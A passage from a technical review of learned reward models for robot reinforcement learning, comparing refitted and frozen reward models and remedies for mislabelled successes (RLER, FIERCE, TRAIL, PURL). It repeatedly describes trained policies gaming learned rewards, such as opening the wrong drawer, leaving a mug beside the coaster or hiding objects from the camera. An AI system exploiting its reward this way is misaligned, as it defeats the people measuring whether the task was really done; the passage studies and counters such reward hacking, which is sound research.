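The videos had no moment-by-moment labels, so the researchers used GVL to generate ten sets of rewards for each pair of rollouts and kept one that agreed with the human preference. The examples were specific to each task, so the gains show that failures from the same task help, but not that failures from other tasks would help as much.

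Tian and colleagues argue that a reward model can't learn its own rate of false positives from successes alone, because a false positive is by definition a failure. This is their reply to the possible objection that the model only needs to indicate when it is unsure, which would make collecting failures unnecessary.

The argument that synthetic failures are unrealistic is convincing, and RoboReward's results on RoboArena fit it well. But unrealistic failures can still be useful, as the reversed videos were for Robometer. Tian and colleagues themselves want better synthetic failures alongside real ones. They didn't test RoboReward or Robometer, both of which learned from some real failures.

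Tian and colleagues mainly recommend that laboratories and companies publish failed rollouts instead of discarding them. That would help whether or not the reward model changes later. Developers could train the reward model on these failures before policy training and then freeze its weights, as Liang and colleagues did, or keep adding new failures as the policy produces them. Tian and colleagues trained no policies, so their experiments can't show which works better. They suggest that the most informative failures include those that look like progress or even completion, the kind a policy produces when it exploits the reward model during training.

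## Whether updating the reward model beats leaving it fixed

In the robot study by Singh and colleagues, a classifier trained only once failed every trial, while refitted classifiers learned the tasks. But the refitted classifiers also had more data, because the fixed one never received the robot's rollouts or the human answers. Few experiments come close to a fair comparison, in which both reward models get the same recordings and labels and differ only in when they learn from them.

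### Asking every question at the start

Christiano and colleagues normally collect comparisons throughout training. In their Atari games, they collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest at a gradually falling rate as the policy learned. For one ablation, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead. Both versions learned from at least 5,000 comparisons per game, and a scripted teacher answered them, so human mistakes can't explain the difference.

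The version with only early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained Pong player misses nearly every ball, so its clips contain many lost points and hardly any won ones. The early comparisons therefore probably taught the reward model a lot about missing the ball but little about winning a point, which the policy still needed to learn once it could return every shot.

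Christiano and colleagues conclude that people should generally give feedback during training instead of all at once beforehand. The ablation supports this for a reward model that has seen only one policy's early behaviour. It is weaker evidence against leaving a broadly trained model such as Robometer fixed.

*CoRe* (2026) offers a similar explanation for video generation. As a video generator trained against a fixed reward model, its reward rose but its image quality fell. The paper attributes this more to a lack of supervision on the kinds of samples that optimisation produces than to an inaccurate reward model. To fix this, *CoRe* keeps refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

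### Learning the chance of success from final outcomes

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, compared a refitted reward model with a fixed one on a physical robot. They call their training loop RLER (reinforcement learning with evolving rewards). The reward model is a vision-language model that takes the instruction and five recent frames from each of two cameras, and estimates the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed.

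The only label for each attempt is whether it succeeded at the end. One way to use that label would be to give every frame of a successful attempt a target of 1 and every frame of a failed attempt a target of 0. This is noisy, because a robot that carries a bowl well and drops it at the last moment gets zeros for the good part too. RLER works backwards from the outcome instead:

target for the last frame = the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure)

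target for an earlier frame = the model's estimate one step later.

With repeated training, information about the outcome spreads from the last frame to earlier ones. A slowly changing copy of the model supplies the estimates for later frames, which keeps the training targets steady.

For example, say that a robot has just gripped a bowl and succeeds from there 60% of the time. One step later, the grip turns out to be firm in five cases out of eight, with a 90% chance of success. In the other three it is loose, with a 10% chance. The average of the later chances is

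(5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.6,

so they give the right target on average. They also vary less than the final outcomes do, with a variance of 0.15 compared with 0.24. Wu and colleagues prove that, given exact estimates for the next step, the average is always right and the variance is never higher.

They also tested both kinds of target on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. One test scored how consistently the estimates rose during successful demonstrations, with 1 as the best score. Working backwards scored 0.84, and giving every frame the final outcome scored 0.37. Working backwards was slightly less accurate about the outcome.

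The policy's reward at each step is the estimated probability minus 1. Without the subtraction, every extra step would add a positive reward, so the policy could get more total reward by taking longer.

RLER gives a failed rollout a final target somewhat above zero if it resembles successful ones, because some rollouts fail only by running out of time. This rule could also raise the reward for failures that look like success, such as leaving a mug just in front of the coaster, which are the kind a policy exploits.

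A reward model of this kind also goes out of date more easily than a success classifier. Whether a mug is on a coaster doesn't depend on the policy, but the chance of success after gripping a carrot depends on what the policy does next. If the starting policy drops half the carrots it grips and the trained policy drops a tenth, the correct estimate rises from 50% to 90%. A fixed model would be wrong even if the policy hadn't exploited it, so refitting has an added advantage here.

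### Two rounds on a physical robot

The robot, a Franka arm, had to move a carrot from a running conveyor belt to a plate and place one shuttlecock onto another. Its starting policy had learned from 20 demonstrations of the carrot task and 60 of the shuttlecock task. RLER then ran for two rounds on each task:

1. The starting policy made 50 attempts. The reward model trained on them, and the policy trained on the resulting rewards.
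2. The improved policy made another 50 attempts. The reward model trained further on these, and the policy trained again.

The fixed version received the same 100 recordings all at once. Its reward model trained on them a single time, and the policy then trained against that model. Both versions had the same total amount of training.

The table gives successes out of the number of test trials. The unfamiliar conditions changed the object's distance, angle, position or colour.

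| Policy | Carrot, all trials | Carrot, unfamiliar conditions | Shuttlecock, all trials | Shuttlecock, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32/50 | 8/25 | 30/50 | 9/20 |
| RLER, after round 1 | 35/50 | 10/25 | 38/50 | 12/20 |
| RLER, after round 2 | 42/50 | 17/25 | 43/50 | 16/20 |
| Fixed reward model | 36/50 | 12/25 | 39/50 | 13/20 |

RLER raised success by 20 points on the carrot task and 26 on the shuttlecock task. Its overall lead over the fixed reward model was smaller, at 12 and 8 points, but rose to 20 and 15 points in unfamiliar conditions.

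Across both tasks, RLER succeeded in 85 of 100 trials and the fixed version in 75. Two equally good policies would show a gap that large about 11% of the time. Seven of the ten extra successes came from two conditions, a carrot near the edge of the arm's reach and a shuttlecock in a new position. The comparison favours refitting but is not conclusive, partly because each result appears to come from a single trained policy.

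Giving both versions the same data was a careful control, but it makes the fixed version unusual. Half of its recordings came from the policy that RLER's first round produced, so a laboratory that never ran the loop wouldn't have them. The experiment therefore compares two schedules for using the same data and leaves out any benefit from collecting better data. The extra recordings did little by themselves, since the fixed version, with all 100, won only one more trial per task than RLER had after its first 50.

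The policy also trained in two stages with RLER but in only one with the fixed reward model. Some of RLER's gain could come from the second stage of training rather than from the updated reward model. Repeating the second stage with the reward model from round 1 would have separated the two effects.

The test also gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. It used implicit Q-learning, an offline method that learns from existing recordings, so the policy couldn't find new false positives by acting as it trained.

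The paper also doesn't say who judged whether each real attempt succeeded. A person presumably did, which would mean 100 outcome labels per task for both versions. RLER's reward model doesn't need frame-by-frame labels or expert videos, but someone or something still has to check the outcomes.

In simulation, where outcomes are known without human labeling, the reward model did well without refitting. It was trained once on 1,600 rollouts from an older policy, then used to train a newer one, which improved by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points across four groups of LIBERO tasks. In the group with the longest tasks, training against this model raised success by 10.8 points, whereas training against Robometer lowered it by 13.8. A fixed model can evidently work well when it has learned from another policy's successes and failures on the same tasks.

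### Refreshing the model or preparing it better

Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) test periodic updates more cleanly in *FIERCE*. They trained a small policy on a physical Franka arm to put a peg in a hole and stack cups, with 300 attempts per task. The reward combined the true outcome of each attempt, a small time penalty and two learned estimates, one of progress so far and one of the risk that the next action will end in failure.

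The network that produces these estimates, called the evaluator, first trains on general robot data and then on local attempts at the task. After that, training alternates between the evaluator and the policy. In each round, the robot collects attempts, and the evaluator trains on recent outcomes. The evaluator is then frozen while the policy trains on recomputed rewards.

Tan and colleagues ran ablations that each removed one stage of the evaluator's training. The frozen version kept both preparation stages but had no later updates, while the policy continued to learn as before.

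| Evaluator | Peg in hole | Cup stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Full training with updates | 91% | 93% |
| Frozen after preparation | 83% | 89% |
| Updated, without initial task training | 77% | 85% |
| Updated, without general robot training | 74% | 81% |

On these tasks, updating the reward model added 8 and 4 percentage points, less than initial training on the task (14 and 8) or general robot training (17 and 12). A frozen reward model with both kinds of training therefore did better than an updated one that had missed either. Combining general robot training with updates worked best.

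These differences come from one training run per condition, and the paper doesn't fully document the number of test trials. The reward included verified outcomes, so the policy couldn't earn the success bonus from a false positive. The learned estimates could still reward it wrongly for intermediate steps, but it had less opportunity to exploit them than when the reward model alone judges success. The failure risk, like RLER's estimate, also depends on what the current policy will do next, so updating has an additional advantage.

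### Why a fixed model can look accurate

Luo and colleagues tested fixed reward models harder, because their policies kept acting and collecting new rewards throughout training. Training against Robometer raised both successes and wrong-drawer failures by more than ten points. RoboReward had the same problem in simulation, where successes rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. The study did not test a refitted version for comparison, but its measurements show why ordinary accuracy tests can miss the error.

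A common test of a reward model is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. On rollouts from the starting policy, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. But only 17% of the failures opened the wrong drawer. Against those failures the figure was 0.539, barely better than guessing. Against the other 83%, which mostly made little progress, it was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

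0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The many easy failures hid the few hard ones. Training then made the hard ones more common.

Robometer appeared to score rollouts on whether a drawer was opening, regardless of which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers changed the instruction to "open the top drawer" and scored the same recordings again, scores for rollouts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, while scores for those that had opened the top drawer fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

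Luo and colleagues connect this to a more general result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025), that low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward a policy gives up compared with the best possible policy. In the earlier example of an arm with 100 false positives, removing 90 of them would greatly reduce prediction error, but regret could stay just as high if the policy can reliably reach one of the other ten.

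### Predicting which errors will grow

Whether a particular error grows also depends on the policy. By the rule given at the start, a type of rollout becomes more common when it outscores the rollouts it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer rollout could replace any other rollout.

Luo and colleagues tested this rule on a second task, in which a simulated arm had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from one of the two positions. The researchers predicted trouble when a nearly red decoy was in that position, but not in two other arrangements.

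The predictions were right. In the flagged arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55, and training raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, that share fell from 18% to zero, so swapping the two cubes was enough to make a harmful fixed reward useful.

This suggests a check to run before training. A person or simulator labels one batch of rollouts from the starting policy, and the researchers compare the average reward of each kind of failure with that of competing behaviours. The batches contained 120 to 512 rollouts, while each training run used 5,040. The check was correct in all nine studies in which the researchers trained the full policy, including seven where they made the prediction beforehand. Someone still has to know which kinds of failure to look for, and the check covers only behaviour that the starting policy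 already shows.

Stronger optimisation can produce worse results. In another drawer experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing different movements. Training made it favour the highest-scoring patterns. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

### Repairing a fixed reward

Refitting isn't the only way to correct such an error. Luo and colleagues left Robometer's weights alone and changed the images it received:

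1. After each simulated rollout, restore the state of the simulator at each of the eight frames that Robometer scores.
2. Put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started.
3. Render the frames again and give them to Robometer with the same instruction.

The updated reward model scores a rollout that opened the wrong drawer as if it had opened nothing. The average score of such rollouts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all rollouts. After the policy trained on the new scores, its success at the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and its wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

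The policies also did better on the physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. The success rate was about the same.

Rendering the frames again without moving the objects didn't help, so the repair depends on putting the objects back. A simpler rule gave no reward whenever another object moved more than a millimetre. Nearly every successful rollout nudged another drawer, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

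The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move individual objects. It also corrects only one kind of error. If the robot opens the right drawer halfway and Robometer scores that as a success, resetting the other drawers won't change the score.

Another experiment is closer to refitting. The researchers trained a verifier, a small classifier that estimates success from the policy's camera features, on 384 rollouts with outcome labels from the simulator. Of these, 288 came from four earlier collections, which included rollouts by policies trained against a learned reward. So the verifier, like a refitted model, had learned from failures that optimisation produced, but its weights stayed fixed in the final experiments.

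These experiments started from a policy that had already trained against RoboReward. Further training against Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Training against the verifier instead raised success by 15.8 points, and the 1.2-point drop in wrong-drawer failures was too small to distinguish from zero. Multiplying the two rewards worked about as well as using the verifier alone.

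The verifier's success suggests that labelled failures from optimised policies can matter more than continual updates. A team could run a few rounds of training, label the failures, fit the reward model to them and freeze it. This would be riskier if the next policy trained for longer or started from different behaviour, because it might find errors in the reward model that earlier policies hadn't.

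### What the highest-scoring rollouts would reveal

Luo and colleagues asked nobody about selected rollouts during training, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of what a person would have seen. This is an inference, not a result of the study. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, and Robometer scored the two groups almost alike. If the highest-scoring rollout were equally likely to be any member of either group, the chance that it showed a wrong-drawer failure would be

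14.1 / (17.2 + 14.1) = 45%.

Twenty-five queries, the number Singh and colleagues used for the mug, would then reveal about 11 wrong-drawer failures. The chance that the first five would all show successes is about 5%, so a person would probably discover the problem quickly.

The true share could be higher or lower, because a highest-score query depends on extreme scores, not averages. In the experiments that started from the RoboReward-trained policy, wrong-drawer failures made up 36% of the two groups combined but 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, out of nearly 21,000. Highest-score queries would therefore be especially good at finding the error in those experiments.

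Finding the error is easier than correcting it. A few "no" answers might be enough to teach a small classifier to check the middle drawer, but their effect on a model with 4 billion weights that has learned to ignore the drawer's position is less clear. The verifier learned from 384 labels. Refitting Robometer on a few dozen answers and then continuing to train the policy would directly test the case for active queries.

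### When new data makes the reward worse

The benefit of updating a reward model depends on the quality of the new labels. RLER and FIERCE both updated their reward models on verified outcomes. In contrast, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes tasks where the observed reward includes a bonus that the policy can earn by cheating. A reward model that kept fitting this reward without a filter would learn to reward the cheating.

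Freezing the reward model before it could learn the bonus worked only if it had already learned the true reward. Otherwise, the policy exploited the frozen model and its performance collapsed. These were not visual rewards for robots, but the same danger arises whenever a robot's labels come from an unreliable source, as when the gripper hid the object from the camera.

A refitted reward model may also be of little use for training another policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that reward models that had learned alongside one policy can fail when used to train new policies from random starting weights. A new policy may learn by a different route and run into errors in the reward model that the original loop never had to correct. A laboratory that wants to reuse its reward model would have to test it on new policies or keep refitting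 it as each one trains.

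## What happens when successful rollouts are labelled as failures

The training loop can also produce unreliable labels. VICE automatically labels the policy's rollouts as negatives, so as the policy improves, more of these negatives show a completed task, and the classifier learns to score them low. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gave an early description of this problem, in which improvement in the policy makes the discriminator less accurate, and the policy then gets worse.

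### How the score for success falls

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the classifier's best possible output is again *D* = *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are the densities of positives and negatives at a state. In the mug example, *p* is 0.9 for a mug on the coaster. While the policy rarely succeeds, *q* is 0.01 and *D* is 0.9/0.91, or 99%. Once the policy succeeds so often that *q* is also 0.9, *D* falls to 50%, although the mug is on the coaster in both cases.

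With log *D* as the reward, success now receives −0.69 instead of −0.01. Bahdanau and colleagues give a reward of 1 when *D* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so in their system the same fall in *D* would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.

How *D* at real success compares with *D* at other states can matter more than how far it has fallen. Suppose the policy now visits the look-alike in front of the coaster with a density of only 0.05, while the effective density of positives there is still 0.1. *D* at the look-alike is then 0.1/0.15, or 67%, which is higher than at real success. Training may draw the policy back to the look-alike, which is one way the loop can start oscillating.

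Human answers only partly solve this, because in VICE-RAQ, Singh and colleagues also leave each confirmed success among the negatives. Deleting that image from the replay buffer would be easy, but the unchecked frames just before and after it would remain negatives, and they probably show the mug on the coaster too.

### When the classifier relies on irrelevant details

If the success examples and the rollouts both show a mug on a coaster, the mug's position no longer helps to tell them apart. The classifier can still lower its training loss by using any other difference between the two sets, such as the lighting if someone took the success photographs in the morning and the robot practised in the afternoon. A classifier that relies on the lighting gives every rollout a low score whatever the policy does, even if it succeeds.

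Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this kind of error with simulated robot arms. They studied GAIL, in which the discriminator learns to tell frames of expert demonstrations from frames of the policy's rollouts, using 100 human demonstrations per task. GAIL performed satisfactorily on a task that required lifting a red block, but failed when they added irrelevant green and blue blocks. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration.

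Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers started the training rollouts with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to tell the two apart, and GAIL did much better. In the second, they gave the discriminator 25 new demonstrations by a human expert. It scored the demonstrations it had trained on close to 1 and the new ones below 0.5, so it classified the new ones as policy rollouts.

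Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode. Nothing relevant to the task has happened by then, so a discriminator can tell a demonstration from a rollout only by irrelevant details. Whenever the discriminator's accuracy on these frames reaches 50%, TRAIL reverses its training on them so that it unlearns the distinction. With the extra blocks, TRAIL's best reward in the first 12 hours was about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for an improved version of GAIL. Both methods also trained on randomly altered images. Without those alterations TRAIL reached only about 10, so it doesn't replace ordinary regularisation.

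Mislabelled successes are not the only cause here, because a discriminator could memorise block positions before any rollout had succeeded. A separate experiment isolates the effect of mislabelling better. It ended rollouts soon after they succeeded, which kept most successful frames out of the negatives. On three tasks (lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it), this worked best when rollouts were stopped using the true task reward. A practical version stopped a rollout once the discriminator's score stayed above the rollout's median for ten steps in a row, and it reached human performance on all three tasks. It was not enough for a harder insertion task or for lifting with the extra blocks.

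This mislabelling should harm VICE somewhat less than GAIL. GAIL's positives include every stage of a demonstration, so a perfect rollout is mislabelled throughout. VICE's positives show only the finished task, so frames in which the arm is still approaching the mug are correctly labelled as failures. Once the mug is on the coaster, successful frames are labelled as failures too, and the danger is similar. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that a policy trained against irrelevant features may settle into states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

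### Labelling each rollout by its outcome

The most direct remedy is to find out which rollouts succeeded and remove them from the negatives. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did this in BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which the policy follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They used the simulator's record of success only to choose which rollouts to remove, never as a reward for the policy, and left the rest of GAIL unchanged.

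They also tested a method that needs no outcome labels. It pairs each rollout with a different, randomly chosen instruction before using it as a negative. For example, a rollout that reached the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball". A second discriminator learns to tell complete demonstrations from unfinished ones. RoboReward creates its failure examples in nearly the same way.

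The table shows success rates with the smallest sets of demonstrations, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Demonstrations | All rollouts as failures | Successful rollouts removed | Instructions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | about 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

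This is the clearest evidence that mislabelled successes do harm, because removing them was the only difference between the first two methods. The harm was much smaller with 64 times as many demonstrations, when removing the successes added only 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. A robot's success classifier usually has far fewer positives than any of these experiments used, which suggests that the problem could be serious there. But a grid world has no lighting, shadows or camera angles, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

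When instructions are swapped, the discriminator no longer sees the policy's rollouts with their true instructions, so it may not learn about the errors that the policy is exploiting. One variant had no second discriminator and took its negatives only from expert demonstrations with swapped instructions. On the last task, with the full set of demonstrations, this variant succeeded 53.1% of the time, against 94.9% for plain GAIL. Żołna and colleagues think the policy was exploiting the discriminator. So training on the policy's rollouts can be better than leaving them out, even if some are mislabelled.

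On a physical robot, a person or a sensor has to supply outcome labels like RLER's for every rollout. Bahdanau and colleagues replaced such labels with a method that takes less work, ranking the stored states by the classifier's own score and discarding the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. In a grid world where the policy moved blocks into position, keeping only the lowest-scoring 25% as negatives gave a stable success rate of 99.5%. When they kept more, training started faster but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

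This rule is risky when a robot exploits its reward model, because the highest-scoring states it discards include the false positives that VICE depends on as negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that discarding too much may remove the reward model's most informative negatives. Singh and colleagues show these same high-scoring states to a person, who could say which of them are successes.

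### Treating rollouts as a mixture

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (PURL), leave the rollouts unlabelled. They assume only that some share η of the rollout data shows success, and correct the training loss accordingly.

The derivation starts from the loss that the classifier would incur if every rollout had the label "failure". Since the rollouts are a mixture, that loss is an average of two parts:

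loss on rollouts = η × (loss on successes) + (1 − η) × (loss on failures).

Nobody knows which rollouts are the successes, but the success examples can stand in for them. Calculating the loss on those examples as if they too had the label "failure", and rearranging, gives

(1 − η) × (loss on failures) = (loss on rollouts) − η × (loss on success examples).

Suppose η is 0.8, the loss on rollouts is 1.5 and the loss on success examples is 1.8. The successes among the rollouts contribute 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 to the rollout loss, which leaves 1.5 − 1.44 = 0.06 for the true failures. Failures make up a fifth of the rollouts, so their average loss is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3, and the classifier already handles them fairly well. Ordinary training would try to reduce the whole 1.5, and 96% of that comes from successes that the classifier is right to score high.

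The complete loss also includes the usual term for scoring the success examples as successes:

η × (loss on success examples as "success") + (loss on rollouts as "failure") − η × (loss on success examples as "failure").

A large neural network can abuse the subtraction. If it memorises the success examples and scores them ever closer to 1, their loss under the label "failure" grows without limit. Say that it rises from 1.8 to 2.0 while the loss on rollouts stays at 1.5. The remainder is then 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, which is impossible for a real average loss. Xu and Denil therefore use a non-negative form, which replaces the last two terms with

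max(−β, (loss on rollouts as "failure") − η × (loss on success examples as "failure")),

where β is zero or a small positive allowance for the noise in small batches of data. If the remainder drops below −β, the algorithm takes a training step that raises it again. (When Xu and Denil write this loss out with logarithms, they swap the success examples and the rollouts in the last part, apparently by mistake.)

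The correction relies on the success examples looking like the policy's own successes. If a person placed the mug by hand and photographed it without the arm in view, the loss on those photographs may be a poor estimate of the loss on successful rollouts.

### Results on simulated manipulation

Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red cube on a blue one. The reward model received camera images, while the policy received the simulator's state. The positive examples came from 50 expert rollouts for lifting and 200 for stacking. Each method had five training runs.

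On the lifting task, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and learned nothing. Heavily regularised GAIL did learn, but the corrected version learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking, the regularised GAIL discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The corrected version did much better but also fell short of the expert.

The researchers then tested the two lifting discriminators on demonstrations held out from training. As the policy improved, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer of them as successes, while the corrected one still accepted them all. Both rejected nearly all of a separate set of failures. These results support the researchers' explanation that the ordinary labels cause the overfitting.

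They also used the correction to keep policies from exploiting a learned reward. They trained a separate reward model on rollouts with known rewards, and a discriminator set the reward to zero for any new state it classified as unlike that training data. Without the discriminator, the arm learned to earn high rewards by dropping the banana with its gripper outside the camera's view and by hiding all the cubes from the camera. A discriminator trained with the corrected loss suppressed these rewards, and the policies did about as well on lifting as with the true reward and reached optimal performance on stacking. A discriminator trained with all rollouts as negatives overfitted, and performance on both tasks improved at first and then declined.

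### What a wrong η does

Xu and Denil point out that η should rise as the policy improves, but they hold it fixed and choose it by trial and error. On the lifting task, the best value was 0.5. A low value made the discriminator classify everything as failure, and a high value made it classify everything as success.

The mug example shows why. Under the corrected loss, the best possible output is η*p*/*q*, capped at 1, where *q* is the density of the policy's visits. Suppose 80% of the policy's images show success and 20% show the look-alike.

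| Training loss | Output at success | Output at the look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all rollouts as failures | 53% | 33% |
| Corrected, η = 0.8 | 90% | 40% |
| Corrected, η = 0.5 | 56% | 25% |
| Corrected, η = 0.1 | 11% | 5% |

With the right η, the classifier again clearly recognises success. With η = 0.1, it treats most successes as failures.

Rollouts are used as negatives to correct false positives, and overestimating η delays that correction early in training. If η is set to 0.8 from the beginning, the look-alike scores 100% until the density of the policy's visits to it exceeds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. At that density, the ordinary loss would already have lowered its score to 56%.

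The correction also can't make a classifier rank real success above a look-alike if the ordinary loss, fitted perfectly, would rank them the other way, because the classifier's output depends on the same ratio, *p*/*q*, with or without the correction. It probably helps mainly by removing most of the pressure on the classifier to find irrelevant differences between the success examples and equally good rollouts.

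Żołna, Novikov and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout a follow-up, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020). They trained on a fixed set of 8,000 episodes per manipulation task. They say roughly 25% of these had succeeded, so η was about twice the true share of successes. They gave the reward model 161 to 298 of the successes as demonstrations and left the other episodes unlabelled. The table gives the average reward over three runs on two of the four tasks, with 1 point for each step, out of 400, on which the task was complete.

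| Reward during training | Slide | Stack a banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, with ordinary regularisation | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| Learned, with the corrected loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The corrected loss helped on both tasks even though η was inaccurate. However, the policy collected no new rollouts, so it couldn't learn to exploit the false positives that an overestimate of η leaves uncorrected. The result is therefore weak evidence about how accurate η must be when the policy keeps collecting rollouts and the reward model is refitted on them.

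Knowing the outcome of each rollout removes the need to choose η and shows which rollouts succeeded, not only how many. None of these experiments compares the two approaches directly. Combining them may be the best use of a few human answers. Xu and Denil propose, but do not test, a loss that combines successes, unlabelled rollouts and some confirmed failures. The "no" answers that VICE-RAQ ignores would supply the confirmed failures.

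### Whether regularisation and early stopping are enough

Defenders of the simple labels accept that the reward for success falls, but they reply that it doesn't fall far enough to matter. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, train a policy with a reward of 1 for every step of an expert demonstration and 0 for everything the policy does itself. A policy that copies the expert perfectly fills its buffer with expert behaviour marked 0. Because training draws half of its examples from the demonstrations, the average reward for that behaviour never drops below

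1 / (1 + λ),

where λ is the weight on the policy's own experience. At the usual value of 1, the minimum is 0.5, the same number as in the mug example. Reddy and colleagues found that the fall did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had levelled off. They add that AIRL, the imitation method on which VICE is based, also tends to need early stopping.

SQIL did about as well as GAIL on image-based games and on controlling simulated bodies. But essentially the same rewards, shown in the first row of the table above, did much worse than a learned reward on the sliding task.

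The case for regularisation comes mainly from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 500,000 policies on ten simulated tasks. On the four easiest, they got excellent results without regularising the discriminator. On harder tasks, spectral normalisation worked best overall, and standard techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, were nearly as good. Xu and Denil's loss generally did worse than these, partly because it needed a much lower learning rate. It did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations, where η = 0.7 was not tuned to the robot's changing success rate.

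These discriminators received measurements such as joint angles, which contain far fewer irrelevant details than a camera image. Żołna and colleagues found in their 2019 study that, with images, spectral normalization helped GAIL only slightly and didn't prevent failure when they added the extra blocks. General smoothing can't select which objects a discriminator ignores, and the discriminator needs the position of the red block to judge whether the arm has lifted it.

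Orsini and colleagues also found that discriminators did best when their negatives came from the largest possible replay buffer. This may help explain why VICE-RAQ succeeded in every test trial on the physical robot despite its mislabelled successes. Suppose the mug policy fails for the first 4,000 of its 6,200 steps, and half of the remaining images show success. Successes then make up 18% of the buffer, and *D* at the goal is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.18), or 83%. If the negatives came only from the latest rollouts, *D* would be 64%. The robot finished training after about an hour and a half, before successes could dominate the buffer.

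Stopping early requires knowing when the policy is good enough, and the learned reward is a poor guide because it falls as the policy succeeds. A person can instead judge a few test rollouts occasionally and stop training when they go well. A robot that must keep practising for weeks, for example because its surroundings change, would still need outcome labels or a corrected loss.

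## Whether the loop settles on a correct reward

To know when it can stop refitting a reward model, a team has to define convergence. It could mean that the reward model stops changing, that the policy stops changing, or that the policy reliably does the task, and each of these can happen without the others. Robometer's weights never changed, yet policies trained with it learned to open the wrong drawer. In the gripper case, the reward model and the policy could both have settled permanently on the trick that fooled the evaluators. Singh and colleagues' robot pushed the mug onto the coaster in every test trial, although further training would probably have kept lowering the classifier's score for success.

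### What VICE's derivation guarantees

In the derivation by Fu and colleagues, the loop settles once the policy's samples match the success examples, because the upward push on the examples' scores then cancels the downward push on the samples' scores. They also compare the policy with the model by their divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and prove that the divergence over individual states and actions is never larger than the divergence over whole rollouts. If training brings the rollout divergence to zero, the policy therefore produces the same states and actions as the model.

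The loop can stay at the correct reward once it is there, but the derivation doesn't show that alternating between training the reward model and training the policy will reach it. The equilibrium may be unstable, in which case small errors would push the loop away from it.

A physical robot's rollouts can't match the success examples exactly. The mug has to travel to the coaster, so the rollouts include images of it on the way, which no success example shows.

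### Two exploits and a harder goal

A made-up example shows how the loop can fail to settle even if every refit works perfectly. The robot has to push a mug onto a coaster (A). It can also leave the mug just in front of the coaster (B), or hold its gripper so that it hides the empty coaster from the camera (C). B and C are easy to reach, but at first the robot manages A in only half its attempts.

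As before, the classifier's optimal score for an image is *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* is the effective density of positives and *q* is the density of negatives. Let *p* be 0.9 at A and 0.05 at each of B and C. In every round, the policy trains until it goes wherever the expected score is highest, and then the classifier trains until its scores are optimal.

Suppose first that the negatives come only from the current policy.

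| Round | Expected score for trying A | B | C | Policy goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | B |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 100% | C |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 5% | B |
| 4 | 50% | 5% | 100% | C |

Each refit corrects the exploit the policy is using. But the negatives from round 2 contain no images of B, so B's score goes back up. The policy then alternates between B and C forever and never practises A.

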